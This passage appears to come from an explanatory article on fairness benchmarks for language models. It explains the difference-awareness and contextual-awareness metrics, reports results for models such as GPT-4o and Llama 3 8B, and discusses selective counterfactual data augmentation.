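| Different | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| Alike | 150 | 150 | 700 |

In the second row, neither group is the correct answer, so the first two columns only count how often the model chose one group or the other. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers in the first row, 600/1,000 = 0.60. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. It is the 600 correct answers divided by the sum of those answers and the 300 unjustified distinctions in the second row, or 600/900 = 0.67. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of 0, although it could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

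The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Adding an instruction to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither gender was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but also led models to make unjustified distinctions.

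Wang and colleagues tested prompts and did not test CDA. Their objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Four of the eight question sets concern facts, such as the law or a country's religious make-up, so a model that gets them wrong has made a factual error. The other four depend on values. One of these treats support for greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented as the correct answer, which many people would dispute. Wang and colleagues accept that users may choose only the sets that match their own values.

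CDA can skip sentences in which the group matters, such as one about conscription. Görge and colleagues swap selectively in this way, but their method leaves more sentences unchanged for some groups than for others. It changed 16% of the sentences that mention gender, but only 6% of those that mention religion and 2% of those that mention age. Skipping a sentence may also not fully protect the fact it contains. When Webster and colleagues replaced some first names, the effect spread to names they had not replaced, and a model might likewise apply what it learned from swapped sentences about engineers to conscripts.

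Someone also has to decide which sentences to swap, and a language model may do this badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but tend to use equal treatment as a shortcut. They prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the group mattered before answering the question. On the four value-based sets, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with simpler prompts.

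The first step was much less accurate than this result suggests. The group matters in exactly half of the questions, but Llama 3 8B classified it as mattering in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "different" for 96.7% of the questions about recruitment and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. Since difference awareness counts only the questions where a distinction is correct, a model can raise its score by choosing "different" almost every time. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct judgement, the final answers hardly improved for two of the four sets.

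A filter for CDA that worked like Llama 3 8B would leave nearly every sentence unswapped, and one that always chose "alike" would also swap the sentences about conscription. Ordinary sentences about engineers are easier to judge than these questions, which the researchers wrote to test difficult distinctions. A developer should still have people check samples of both swapped and skipped sentences, separately for each group, before training on the data.
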